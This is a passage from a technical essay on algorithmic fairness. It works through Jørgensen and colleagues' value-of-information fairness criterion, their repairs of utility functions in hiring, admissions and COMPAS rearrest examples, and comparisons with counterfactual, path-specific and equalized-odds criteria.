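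*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. The labels are past admission decisions. Adding race raised the average predicted probability of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The AUC again barely changed, from 0.838 to 0.839.

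The study also reports error rates after the model's probabilities have become yes-or-no predictions. From these we can work out what share of each group the model marks for admission:

| Group | Actually admitted | Marked for admission, race withheld | Marked for admission, race supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| Black | 28.4% | 23.4% | 17.4% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 19.8% | 14.1% |

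Supplying race increases the gap between White and Black patients from 14.4 to 21.2 percentage points, compared with 15.1 in the labels. The gap between White and Hispanic patients grows from 18.0 to 24.5 points, compared with 18.4 in the labels. Although the researchers trained the model with cross-entropy, a P-admissible loss, supplying race made the gaps in its yes-or-no predictions larger than those in the labels, probably because of the threshold.

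This matters for patients who need a bed. Among Black patients whom doctors admitted, the share that the model marked for admission fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. Among Hispanic patients, it fell from 48.9% to 38.9%. Licoppe and colleagues advise against including race in such models without first evaluating its effect. They also note that past admissions may reflect unequal care as well as need, in which case even matching the gap between groups in past admissions would not show that a model is fair.

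Language models fit the theory less well, because nobody has optimised them for the particular prediction. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models predicted how Americans voted in 2020 from short personal profiles. When the profile included gender, the gap between men and women in the predictions of Anthropic's model Claude was 3.6 times the gap in voters' own reports. When the profile left gender out, it was 1.3 times. Given only one attribute, such as race, Claude assigned every member of a group to the same candidate in all 20 repetitions. An optimal predictor with a P-admissible loss would have reproduced the real gap, so the corollary is no reason to supply attributes to a model that exaggerates what they imply.

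Even a model trained for its task can make errors that differ between groups when the attribute is among its inputs. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) found that race was an influential input in their models of opioid treatment, but that the models overestimated how likely Black patients were to stop treatment early.

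In other studies, including or excluding the attribute made little difference. For mortgages, *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that including race had a neutral to minimal effect on fairness for three of the five types of model tested. In education, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) found that leaving out sensitive attributes barely affected performance and was not an effective way to achieve fairness. Both results would be expected if the other inputs already contain most of the attribute's information about the label.

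Some developers respond to proxies by not only excluding the attribute but also training the model so that nobody can recover it from the model's internal representation of a person. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested this on several datasets. On Adult, a standard set of US census records, the gap in average predictions fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the gap in error rates rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.79. On the Dutch dataset, the gap in average predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.01, while the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 and the AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.71.

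Some of this damage is unavoidable. If the groups' true rates differ by 20 percentage points and a model gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%. Parikh and colleagues note that this minimum error may fall entirely on one group.

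## Changing a utility function that rewards inferring the attribute

An organisation whose objective fails the fairness test needs a new one, but the definition of fairness alone gives little help in choosing it. As Jørgensen and colleagues point out, a constant utility function, which assigns the same number to every outcome, is VoI-fair whatever the essential features are, because no information, including the sensitive attribute, can improve a decision under it. But a hospital with a constant utility function would have no reason to prefer one applicant to another. A method of repair therefore needs a rule that keeps the new objective close to the old one.

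### The closest fair function

Write v for the original utility function, F for the essential features and v′ for a possible replacement. Definition 4.2 in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper measures the distance between v and v′ as

the largest value of E[(v − v′)²] under any available policy

where the available policies are those that the organisation could follow with its usable decision inputs. Among all the F-VoI-fair functions, the definition selects one with the smallest distance from v. Jørgensen and colleagues call it a *v-corresponding F-VoI-fair utility function*. "The closest fair function" is a shorter name for it.

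Taking the largest value guards against a replacement that matches the original only for the people the current policy selects. In hiring, rejecting an applicant usually has zero utility under both functions, so only the people hired contribute to the difference. The distance is then the average squared difference for a policy that hires everyone.

Searching every possible function is rarely practical, so Jørgensen and colleagues usually restrict the search to a family, such as weighted sums of a few variables. If no function in the family is fair, they suggest looking for the one under which S has the least value relative to F.

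The choice of family matters because, without a restriction, the closest fair function may change too little. Suppose a firm's only essential feature is quality of work, good and poor workers are equally common in two equally large groups, and a hire has the following expected utility:

| | Original: group A / group B | Closest fair function | Equal utility at each quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | +10 / +2 | +10 / +2 | +6 / +6 |
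| Poor work | +2 / −6 | 0 / −6 | −2 / −2 |
| Distance from the original | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The original function is unfair because a firm that knew an applicant's work was poor would still hire the applicant if they were from group A. Lowering the utility of that hire from 2 to 0 is enough to satisfy the definition, since rejecting all poor workers is then optimal whether or not the firm knows their group. No other fair function that keeps zero for rejections is closer to the original. But under this function, a firm that sees only an applicant's group expects +5 from group A and −2 from group B, so it hires everyone from A and nobody from B, as it did before the change. With the function in the last column, the same firm expects +2 from each applicant and hires them all.

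This is the weakness of the definition described earlier. Minimising the distance makes it worse, because the smallest sufficient change tends to stop where a fully informed decision is about to flip. The stricter condition, which the function in the last column satisfies, would avoid the problem.

### Biased ratings of medical staff

In Jørgensen and colleagues' main worked example, the family of functions is narrow enough to rule out such minimal repairs. A hospital hires medical staff and judges them after a year by their patients' recovery rate, M, and their colleagues' rating, N. The recovery rate is the only essential feature. With one of the two sets of numbers in the paper, the model is:

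- S is +1 or −1, equally often
- qualifications = 2S + noise
- how much the interviewers like the applicant = S + noise
- M = 4 × qualifications + noise
- N = 3 × interviewers' liking + noise
- utility of a hire = 5N + 6M

The noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. The scales are arbitrary, so a recovery rate can be negative. The hospital observes S, the qualifications, and the interviewers' liking, but learns M and N only after hiring. Jørgensen and colleagues assume that the influence of S on liking, which carries over into the ratings, is an unwanted bias.

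Among people with the same S and M, the average rating is 3S, because M adds no information about N once S is known. The average utility of hiring them is therefore 15S + 6M, which is positive for M above −2.5 in group +1 but only for M above +2.5 in group −1. A hospital that knew an applicant's recovery rate lay between these two values would gain from knowing the group, so the utility function is unfair. Even a hospital that could foresee each applicant's utility perfectly, and hired exactly those above zero, would still reward the favoured group for its colleagues' bias.

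To repair the function, Jørgensen and colleagues consider all functions of the form w₁S + w₂N + w₃M for a hire and zero for a rejection. Given S and M, such a function has an average of

(w₁ + 3w₂)S + w₃M

If the coefficient of S is not zero, the best decision depends on S for some recovery rates. The function is therefore fair exactly when w₁ = −3w₂. For other parameters, the 3 becomes the product of the group's effect on liking and the effect of liking on the rating.

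Many weights satisfy this condition, and the distance rule selects among them. Write N as 3S + e, where e is the part of the rating that has nothing to do with the group or the recovery rate. The difference between the original and a fair candidate is then

(15S + 5e + 6M) − (w₂e + w₃M) = 15S + (5 − w₂)e + (6 − w₃)M

Setting w₂ to 5 removes the middle term. What remains is smallest on average when (w₃ − 6)M is the best linear prediction of 15S from M. The coefficient of that prediction is 15 times the covariance of S and M, divided by the variance of M, or 15 × 8/81 = 1.48. The closest fair function in this family is therefore

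−15S + 5N + 7.48M

which matches the weights in the paper. Jørgensen and colleagues also give a simpler fair function, which subtracts 15S and leaves the weight on recovery at 6. The optimal policies for the three functions have the following hiring rates:

| Utility of a hire | Distance from the original | Hired from group +1 | Hired from group −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5N + 6M | 0 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
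| −15S + 5N + 6M | 225 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| −15S + 5N + 7.48M | 47 | 96.3% | 3.7% |

The groups' hiring rates stay far apart because the example gives them very different qualifications, which the hospital may legitimately consider.

The extra 1.48 on recovery is harder to justify, because nothing in the example suggests that the hospital undervalued recovery. The weight rises because recovery rates correlate with S, so weighting them more heavily restores some of the favouritism that the first term removes. The biased ratings gave group +1 an average advantage of 30 points, and the heavier weight restores 23.7 of them. The effect is larger with the paper's second set of numbers, where the original function is 2N + M and the closest fair function is −48S + 2N + 4.06M, so the weight on recovery quadruples.

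One can defend the result on the grounds that recovery is essential, so a member of group −1 whose patients do well also benefits from the heavier weight. Still, the result came from trying to stay close to a biased objective. A hospital that had good reasons for a weight of 6 should probably keep it and use the simpler repair.

Both repairs also depend on the assumption that the group difference in ratings is prejudice, because they remove any difference that the recovery rate does not account for. If one group's members really were better at teamwork, they would remove the reward for that too, unless the hospital added teamwork to the essential features.

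### Estimating the repair from hiring records

A real hospital would have to estimate these weights from its records, which contain recovery rates and ratings only for the people it hired. Jørgensen and colleagues simulate 10,000 applicants to a hospital that used to hire partly at random. An applicant's chance of being hired was between 10% and 100%, and rose with qualifications and with the interviewers' liking. Their algorithm then proceeds as follows:

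1. Use *rejection sampling* to make the records representative of all applicants. This means keeping each hired person's record with a probability inversely proportional to that person's chance of being hired. Someone who had a 10% chance stays in the sample for certain, and someone who had a 50% chance stays with a probability of 20%. About 1,000 records remain.
2. For a given set of weights, predict the utility by linear regression, first from M alone and then from M and S. Add up the squared coefficient of S and the squared changes in the other coefficients. The sum, L₁, is zero if S adds nothing.
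3. Calculate L₂, the average squared difference from the original utility.
4. Find the weights that minimise K × L₁ + L₂, starting with K = 1. If L₁ is still above 0.0001, double K and search again.

The number K is a penalty for unfairness, and doubling it forces the solution towards the fair functions while L₂ keeps it near the original. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the estimates for the first set of numbers were as follows:

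| Weight on | Derived value | Average estimate | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | −15 | −14.98 | −16.98 to −13.03 |
| N | 5 | 5.00 | 4.97 to 5.02 |
| M | 7.48 | 7.48 | 7.29 to 7.69 |

The published table gives −4.97 as the lower limit for N, which appears to be a misprint. For the second set, the average estimate of the weight on S was −47.99, compared with a derived value of −48.

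The method is therefore right on average, but a hospital has only one set of records, so its correction for S could easily be off by an eighth. The hospital also has to know how likely it was to hire each past applicant, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of being hired. An employer that never hired anyone without a certain degree has no outcomes for people without it, and reweighting can't supply them. However, the algorithm needs no causal graph, since it relies only on averages and correlations in the data. Jørgensen and colleagues regard the algorithm as a simple illustration and list the general problem of inferring a closest fair function from observed data as open.

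### Choosing an offset for admissions

In the simulated mathematics department discussed earlier, whether the objective needs repair depends on F, the essential feature. Of the department's 100,000 applicants, 30,000 would graduate if admitted, and it admits half. Its objective is the number of graduates, which needs no repair if F is graduation but does if F is the test score, because majority applicants are more likely to graduate than minority applicants with the same score.

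Jørgensen and colleagues repair the second case by adding a fixed *offset*, w, to the utility for each admitted member of the majority. To find w, they simulate a department that admits everyone, which shows who would graduate. They then adjust w until the best policy based on test score and group does no better than the best policy based on test score alone. This gives w = −0.070, which roughly cancels the gap in graduation chances between majority and minority applicants with borderline test scores.

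In one simulated round of admissions, the department used test scores, résumé scores and group membership, with these results:

| | Original utility | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Students who graduate | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority students who graduate | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The offset raises the minority's admission rate from about 33% to 39% and lowers the majority's from about 58% to 55%. Over 100 simulations, the department admitted 2,089 more minority students on average (with 5% and 95% quantiles of 1,872 and 2,346), and 426 more minority students graduated (376 to 490). Total graduates fell by 76 (31 to 113).

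That is a loss of one graduate for every 27 places reallocated. The loss is small because the offset changes decisions only for applicants near the borderline. A minority applicant can displace a majority applicant whose chance of graduating is up to seven percentage points higher, though the average difference is about half that. But borderline applicants of both groups are unlikely to graduate in this simulation. Of the 2,057 additional minority students in the table, only 394 graduate. Neither version of the utility counts any harm to a student who enrols and drops out.

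Others have proposed the same kind of term. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* discusses utility functions that favour both academic preparation and a diverse student body. In a 2022 paper, Hamed Nilforoshan and others also add an offset for group membership, but treat its size as an arbitrary constant that expresses how much a university values diversity. In Jørgensen and colleagues' approach, the essential features determine the size, which they see as an advantage.

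They do determine it, but different choices of F give offsets with different signs:

| Essential features | Is the original utility fair? | Who benefits from the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation | yes | nobody, as no repair is necessary |
| Test score | no | the minority |
| Test score and résumé score | no | the majority |

Jørgensen and colleagues mention that the objective is also unfair in the last case, but do not pursue it. Minority applicants are more likely to graduate than others with the same two scores, so an offset that makes group membership useless must favour the majority. A university that treated both scores as legitimate grounds for admission would therefore have to correct in the opposite direction.

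Jørgensen and colleagues chose the test score to avoid the higher threshold that minority applicants face when résumé scores are missing. But the policies compared in their simulation use résumé scores, and with those the original objective already favours a minority applicant over a majority applicant with the same scores. The offset adds to this advantage. Someone might reasonably accept their argument for the offset when résumé scores are missing but reject it when the scores are available.

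The paper's example of hiring for heavy physical work leads to the same conclusion. If no feature is essential, not even strength, the closest fair function in the family of weighted sums is a person's strength minus the average strength of their group. Hair length carries no information about this quantity, so a firm that knows only hair length no longer has a reason to use it and can treat all applicants alike. But a firm that could measure strength would hire everyone above their own group's average. With group averages of +1 and −1, it would hire a member of the weaker group with a strength of −0.5 and reject a member of the stronger group with a strength of +0.5.

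### Predicting rearrest

Jørgensen and colleagues also try their approach on real data. COMPAS is a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and American judges consult such ratings when deciding on bail and sometimes on sentences. The news organisation ProPublica published records of people COMPAS had rated, including whether they reoffended within two years. Jørgensen and colleagues use the records of African-American and Caucasian defendants to train a new predictor. Its inputs are age, sex, race, number of prior offences, degree of the charge (misdemeanour or felony) and the COMPAS rating.

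The decision D is a predicted risk between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 otherwise. The utility is the negative of the *Brier score*, which is the average of (D − Y)². Charge degree is the only essential feature.

With squared error, race has value relative to charge degree whenever the two racial groups' average outcomes differ among people with the same charge degree. Jørgensen and colleagues tested for this by training one model on charge degree alone and another on charge degree and race, using half of the data, and comparing them on the other half. The model with race had higher utility (p = 0.003), so the utility function is unfair by their definition.

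They then add a penalty to the utility for African-American defendants:

−(D − Y)² − λD

The penalty makes high predictions for this group costly. They choose the λ for which race has the least value relative to charge degree, train a predictor with all the inputs, and test it on data they have set aside. The averages over 20 random splits of the data, with the smallest and largest values, are:

| | Original utility | Modified utility |
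|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.27 (0.19–0.35) |
| Average predicted risk, African-Americans | 0.56 (0.55–0.58) | 0.44 (0.40–0.48) |
| Average predicted risk, Caucasians | 0.43 (0.40–0.44) | 0.43 (0.40–0.44) |
| Brier score | 0.205 (0.197–0.213) | 0.215 (0.202–0.228) |

A predictor that gives everyone the same risk has a Brier score of 0.250. The modified predictor therefore keeps a little over three quarters of the original's improvement over this baseline.

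### What the penalty does to a prediction

Suppose an African-American defendant has a probability p of a recorded reoffence. The expected utility of predicting D is

−(D² − 2pD + p) − λD

The slope of expected utility with respect to the prediction D is 2p − 2D − λ, where p is the prediction without the penalty. Expected utility is therefore highest at D = p − λ/2. The penalty lowers each affected prediction by λ/2, which is 0.135 at the average λ of 0.27. The average prediction for African-Americans would then fall from 0.56 to 0.425. The reported figure is 0.44, partly because predictions cannot go below zero, so the smallest ones fall by less.

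The same formula explains the size of λ. For someone who knows the charge degree, race becomes useless when λ/2 equals the gap between the groups' reoffending rates at that degree. There are two charge degrees but only one λ, so λ/2 can equal both gaps only if they are the same.

After this change, the predictions are no longer *calibrated*. If they were, about 44% of people with a predicted risk of 44% would have a recorded reoffence. A prediction of 0.44 still corresponds to a 44% probability for a Caucasian defendant, but to about 57.5% for an African-American defendant. If a judge detained everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, the effective threshold would be a probability of 50% for Caucasians and 63.5% for African-Americans. Someone may want different thresholds, although their legality is a separate question, but a judge who reads the prediction as a probability would not know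 that they differ. It seems clearer to leave the forecast calibrated and put the adjustment in the utility of the bail decision.

The form of the penalty also determines whose predictions change. Raising every Caucasian defendant's prediction by 0.135 would make race equally useless given the charge degree, without lowering anyone's predicted risk. The distance rule does not favour the published repair either. Jørgensen and colleagues note that continuous decisions such as predicted risks may need a different measure of distance, and their one-parameter family gives a distance rule no alternatives to choose between. In a wider family, the measure in Definition 4.2 would favour splitting the change between the groups, because it squares each difference and so gives two small changes less weight than one large one. If the groups were equally large, lowering one group's predictions by 0.0675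 and raising the other's by the same amount would halve the distance. The closest repair would then raise Caucasian defendants' predicted risk above what the data suggest, and few people would regard that as the natural remedy.

### Charge degree, prior arrests and biased outcomes

Charge degree explains little of the difference in average predictions between the groups, so the repair removes almost all of that difference. The averages change from 0.56 and 0.43 to 0.44 and 0.43. If the number of prior offences were also essential, λ would only have to cancel the gap between defendants with the same number of prior offences. That gap is probably smaller, since one explanation for Black defendants' higher risk scores is that they are more likely to have prior arrests.

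The way police work is a possible reason to leave out prior offences. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans. An arrest record therefore reflects where a person lives as well as what they have done.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show how this affects predictions. If two people have the same number of prior arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. That person is also likely to offend less in future if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour. But that person is more likely to be rearrested. In the paper's simulation, adding neighbourhood to a model always improved its predictions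 of rearrest, but made its predictions of offending worse when neighbourhood had only a weak effect on behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding an input has this effect whenever the prediction is linear in that input and, given the other inputs, the input correlates positively with one outcome and negatively with the other.

The same could be true of race if it is a proxy for how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood. Race would then have value for predicting rearrest, but using it would make a predictor worse at predicting offending.

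This matters for the COMPAS experiment because its outcome is rearrest. ProPublica counted people as having reoffended if they had a new arrest that involved fingerprinting and a charge. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such data are racially biased. They cite figures that put Black people at 29% of drug arrests in the United States but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. They also note that ProPublica, when processing its data, mistakenly applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which makes reoffending look more common than it was.

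In an experiment with COMPAS data, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai forced a model to classify Black and other defendants as high-risk at nearly equal rates. The model's accuracy, measured against the biased outcome, fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. They conclude that such a drop is a poor measure of what society loses through fairness.

By the same reasoning, the rise in the Brier score from 0.205 to 0.215 may not reflect a real loss of accuracy. But biased rearrest data do not show that the modified predictions are better, either. Suppose that the data overstate the risk of African-American defendants by an amount b and are correct for Caucasians. The original predictions for African-Americans are then too high by b, while the modified ones are off by the difference between b and 0.135. The modification improves them only if b exceeds about 0.07. Nobody can estimate b from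 these data, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai observe that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. Jørgensen and colleagues' λ does not depend on any estimate of b. It removes the gap in rearrest at each degree of charge, whether the gap comes from policing or from behaviour.

Making future offending the essential feature would address the objection more directly. Rearrest would then correspond to the colleagues' ratings in the hospital example, and offending to the recovery rate. The utility function would be unfair if and only if people who offend equally often have different chances of rearrest depending on their race, and the repair would remove only that difference. Calculating the repair would require estimates of offending that do not come from the police. Surveys provide such estimates for drug use.

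## How the criterion differs from causal and statistical fairness criteria

Most other fairness criteria apply to decisions rather than objectives, and are either causal or statistical. Causal criteria limit how far the sensitive attribute may influence a decision. Statistical criteria require decisions to be independent of the attribute, either among everyone or among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Jørgensen and colleagues argue for VoI-fairness largely by finding cases where one of these criteria permits or requires a policy that looks wrong. Some of these cases are convincing, but a few also count against VoI-fairness.

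### Counterfactual fairness

A policy is *counterfactually fair* if each person would have had the same chance of each decision with a different value of the sensitive attribute. The comparison includes everything that the different attribute would have caused. In symbols, for all values s and s′ of the attribute S and every decision d,

Pr(D with S set to s′ = d | inputs, S = s) = Pr(D = d | inputs, S = s)

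Suppose a college considers a Black applicant with a test score of 70. If the applicant had been White, they might have gone to a different school and scored 75. Counterfactual fairness requires the same chance of admission in both cases. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) interpret criteria of this kind as a formal version of disparate treatment. Such criteria go further than excluding the attribute because they also cover inputs that the attribute influences.

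To predict when an objective leads to violations, Everitt and colleagues use response incentives. As mentioned earlier, an attribute has one if every optimal policy responds to it, which means that changing the attribute would change at least one decision. The test on a graph has two steps:

1. Delete the arrows into the decision from all inputs that are not requisite.
2. Look for a path from the attribute to the decision that follows the arrows. The graph admits a response incentive if and only if there is one.

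Their Theorem 14 links the two ideas: all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair exactly when the attribute has a response incentive.

This differs from value of information, as the example of a university that predicts grades shows. In that example, race affects grades only through the high school and the quality of its education, and gender does not affect grades.

| Inputs | Can race have value of information? | Can race have a response incentive? |
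|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | no | yes |
| Gender only | yes | no |

When the high school is an input, the prediction depends on race through the school. Everitt and colleagues propose ending the incentive for unfairness by removing the high school, so that race no longer influences any input. In this graph, the university would then have to predict the same grade for everyone, because gender is uninformative.

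VoI-fairness gives the same result for both versions because it does not depend on the inputs. If quality of education is the essential feature, the objective of accurate prediction is fair, because race does not further help predict grades once quality of education is known. Someone who thinks students should not suffer for having attended a poor school would reject that choice of essential feature and would probably prefer the result given by counterfactual fairness.

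Counterfactual fairness can also be too permissive. In Jørgensen and colleagues' hiring example, an applicant's age and gender help to predict future parental leave, but the leave has no causal effect on the application. Changing whether someone will take leave would therefore not change their application, so every policy based on applications is counterfactually fair with respect to leave, including one that screens out likely parents. Testing for gender as well, which does influence applications, would catch many such policies, but not one that infers leave from age alone.

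### Policies that ignore everything the attribute affects

The more serious objection is that counterfactual fairness can rule out every useful policy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove this for a college that sees only race and a test score that race influences. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take an applicant with the highest chance of admission under the policy.
2. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over the scores that the applicant might have had as a member of the other group.
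3. If any score was possible, the average can equal the maximum only if everyone in the other group has the maximum chance.
4. Applicants in the first group must match the average for their own counterfactual versions in the other group, so they have the maximum chance too.

The college must therefore hold a lottery. The paper's general result, Theorem 2, is that a policy may depend only on features that the attribute does not affect. If the college also records age, and race does not affect age, the college may select by age but not by test score.

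Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to a noisier version of the college with biased grades. A grade is now ability + αS + error, and an applicant would have had a different error in the other group. Suppose α is 1 and the two errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The VoI-fair policy subtracts the bias and admits everyone whose adjusted grade is positive, which admits half of each group and yields 0.28 per applicant.

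An applicant from group +1 with a grade of 2 has an adjusted grade of 1, so the policy is certain to admit them. If the same person had been in the other group, their adjusted grade would have averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.22, giving them a 66% chance of a positive adjusted grade and therefore of admission. This difference violates counterfactual fairness. Only policies that ignore both the grade and the group satisfy counterfactual fairness, and their expected utility is 0.

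The verdict depends on whether applicants would have had the same error in either group, which no data could show because nobody ever observes one applicant's grade in both groups. If the error would have been the same, the adjusted grade would not change and the policy would pass. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception, in which changing the attribute shifts the score by a constant, but consider it unrealistic.

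Defenders have two replies. The first is that the policy should be based on the underlying trait, not on the features that the attribute distorts. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, illustrate this with a car insurer. A customer's preference for red cars is the sum of a group effect and a tendency to drive aggressively, so the insurer can subtract the group effect and base premiums on the tendency alone. But this works only if the insurer can recover the trait exactly, which random errors prevent.

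The other reply is to compare averages instead of individuals. Some causal criteria require only that a group's overall admission rate would stay the same if its members had belonged to the other group. Theorem 2 does not apply to these criteria, and the VoI-fair policy in the noisy example satisfies them because the admission rate is 50% in both cases. They are weaker, however, because the decision for any particular applicant could still change.

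All these criteria also need an account of what changing somebody's race would mean. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by studying perceived race, for instance by changing the name on an application. VoI-fairness doesn't need such an account because it compares only what different decision-makers know.

### Path-specific fairness

Counterfactual fairness counts every causal path from the attribute to the decision as unfair. Under *path-specific fairness*, the person applying the criterion labels some paths as unfair and accepts the others. A policy passes if changing the attribute along only the unfair paths would not change the probability of any decision.

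Nilforoshan and colleagues give an example in which race influences educational opportunities. Opportunities affect the test score both through academic preparation and directly, for instance through access to test coaching. A college might accept the influence through preparation but not the direct one. To calculate an applicant's counterfactual decision, one proceeds in this order:

1. Change race and work out which opportunities the applicant would have had.
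2. Keep the applicant's actual preparation.
3. Work out the test score from the changed opportunities and the actual preparation.
4. Apply the policy to the changed score and the applicant's actual race.

If the criterion requires equality for every combination of race and score, it again leads to a lottery in this example, even though the college considered only one path unfair.

A 2017 paper by Niki Kilbertus and others takes a related approach. It defines a *resolving variable* as one that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Under this approach, a decision counts as discriminatory if any causal path from the attribute to the decision is not blocked by a resolving variable.

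Choosing essential features takes a similar kind of judgement to labelling paths or variables. But labelling a path settles how the attribute may influence a decision, while choosing an essential feature settles what may justify the decision, even if nobody can observe that feature before the decision is made. As the Berkeley comparison showed, the right label for a path can depend on the objective.

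Path labels also depend on the direction of causation, which may not be identifiable from data. In the hospital example, the attribute influences how much interviewers like an applicant, and a path-specific criterion can label that influence unfair. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a variant with the same observable data in which a common cause affects both the attribute and how much interviewers like the applicant. The attribute then has no causal path through liking, so the hospital's original policy, which rewards the interviewers' bias, passes one version of path-specific fairness. The objective fails VoI-fairness in both variants, because VoI-fairness depends only on the probabilities.

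In more recent causal work, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024, *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*) address this by treating association through common causes as a *spurious effect*, which a designer can remove alongside the direct effect and the indirect effect through intermediate variables. They also defend causal criteria by arguing that tracing a disparity to its mechanisms lets people decide which mechanisms are discriminatory. Neither an overall gap in outcomes nor a value of information identifies those mechanisms.

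### A path with two uses

A label applies to a whole path, but a policy can use one path for several purposes. Suppose the hospital can no longer see applicants' qualifications and knows only their group and how much the interviewers like them. It must label the direct path from group to decision as unfair, because otherwise it could prefer one group. It must also label the path through liking as unfair, because of the bias. Jørgensen and colleagues object that these labels also stop the hospital from using the group to predict recovery rates, which they think it should do here.

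Their own parameters make this hard to accept. Take the hospital's repaired utility function, −15S + 5N + 6M, where N is the colleagues' rating and M the recovery rate. Since qualifications differ greatly between the groups, the expected utility of a hire is

15 × (liking − S) + 48S

The term in brackets is an applicant's liking relative to the group average, and it has a standard deviation of 1. It would have to be more than 3.2 standard deviations from zero to outweigh the group term.

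| Policy | Hired from group +1 | Hired from group −1 | Expected utility per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoI-fair | 99.9% | 0.1% | 24.0 |
| Best policy with both paths labelled unfair | 50% | 50% | 6.0 |

The path-specific policy removes the bias by comparing each applicant with the average for their group. It loses three quarters of the utility, but under the VoI-fair policy, hiring depends almost entirely on group, which is the same statistical discrimination as in the firm that cannot measure strength. The example shows that labeling a causal path as fair or unfair cannot separate correction from prediction, but it is less clear that the hospital should be allowed to do both.

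### Equalized odds and conditional statistical parity

Statistical criteria need no causal graph. The simplest, *statistical parity* (also called *demographic parity*), requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group. This rules out even a perfect predictor if the groups' base rates differ. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed *equalized odds*, which requires decisions to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that the groups must have equal rates of positive decisions among people with a positive outcome, and also among people with a negative one. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains that a perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion, whatever the base rates.

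*Conditional statistical parity* requires decisions to be independent of the sensitive attribute among people who share a set of legitimate features. As with VoI-fairness, someone has to choose those features.

Jørgensen and colleagues test both criteria on a college that observes each applicant's ability and group. The college's utility is +0.5 for each admitted member of group 1 and −0.5 for each admitted member of group 0, so it does not depend on ability. The groups are equally large and both have an average ability of 0, but the variance is 1 in group 1 and 2 in group 0. Ability serves as the outcome for equalized odds and as the legitimate feature for conditional statistical parity, so the two criteria coincide and require that applicants of equal ability have the same chance of admission.

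The college can then use only ability, and it does best to admit people at every level of ability where group 1 is in the majority. For an ability of a, this means that the density of the first normal distribution must exceed that of the second:

1. e^(−a²/2) / √(2π) > e^(−a²/4) / √(4π)
2. Multiplying both sides by √(4π) · e^(a²/2) gives √2 > e^(a²/4).
3. Taking logarithms gives a² < 2 ln 2, so a lies between −1.18 and 1.18.

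The college uses ability as a proxy for group membership. It admits people of middling ability and rejects the most and least able. It admits 76% of group 1 and 59% of group 0. Everyone with an ability above 1.18 is rejected, which is 12% of group 1 and 20% of group 0.

Defenders of equalized odds can point out that it gives equally able people equal treatment, as intended, and reduces the college's gain from discrimination from 0.25 to 0.04 per applicant. Equalized odds was meant for predictors whose purpose is accuracy, and no constraint on decisions can make a college value ability if its objective places no value on it. That supports Jørgensen and colleagues' advice to look at the objective. The college's objective fails their test when ability is the essential feature.

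But their own repair method does no better in this case. Among functions that keep zero utility for rejections, the closest fair function changes, at each level of ability, the utility of whichever group adds less to the distance from the original function. It raises the utility of admitting members of group 0 to zero for abilities between −1.18 and 1.18, and lowers the utility of admitting members of group 1 to zero elsewhere. Admitting exactly the people with middling ability is then a VoI-fair policy. So is admitting all of group 1 and none of group 0, because knowing the group alone is enough to achieve the highest utility.

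Equalized odds also causes problems when the objective is fair. In the example where grades are less accurate for one group, suppose the college sets one grade threshold per group. It would need a lower threshold for the group with noisier grades to give very able applicants the same chance in both groups, but a higher one to do the same for very weak applicants. It can therefore satisfy equalized odds only by admitting everyone or nobody, and admitting nobody is better because the average applicant is below the bar. The college could also satisfy the criterion by adding noise to the more accurate grades until they were as unreliable as the others, but with equally large groups this would reduce utility from 17.4 to 9.8 per 1,000 applicants.

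The choice of outcome also matters. Dutta and colleagues describe a university whose past selection scores are partly based on biased recommendation letters. A model that exactly reproduces those scores, including their bias, satisfies equalized odds. Conditional statistical parity, with an unbiased test score as the legitimate feature, detects the bias.

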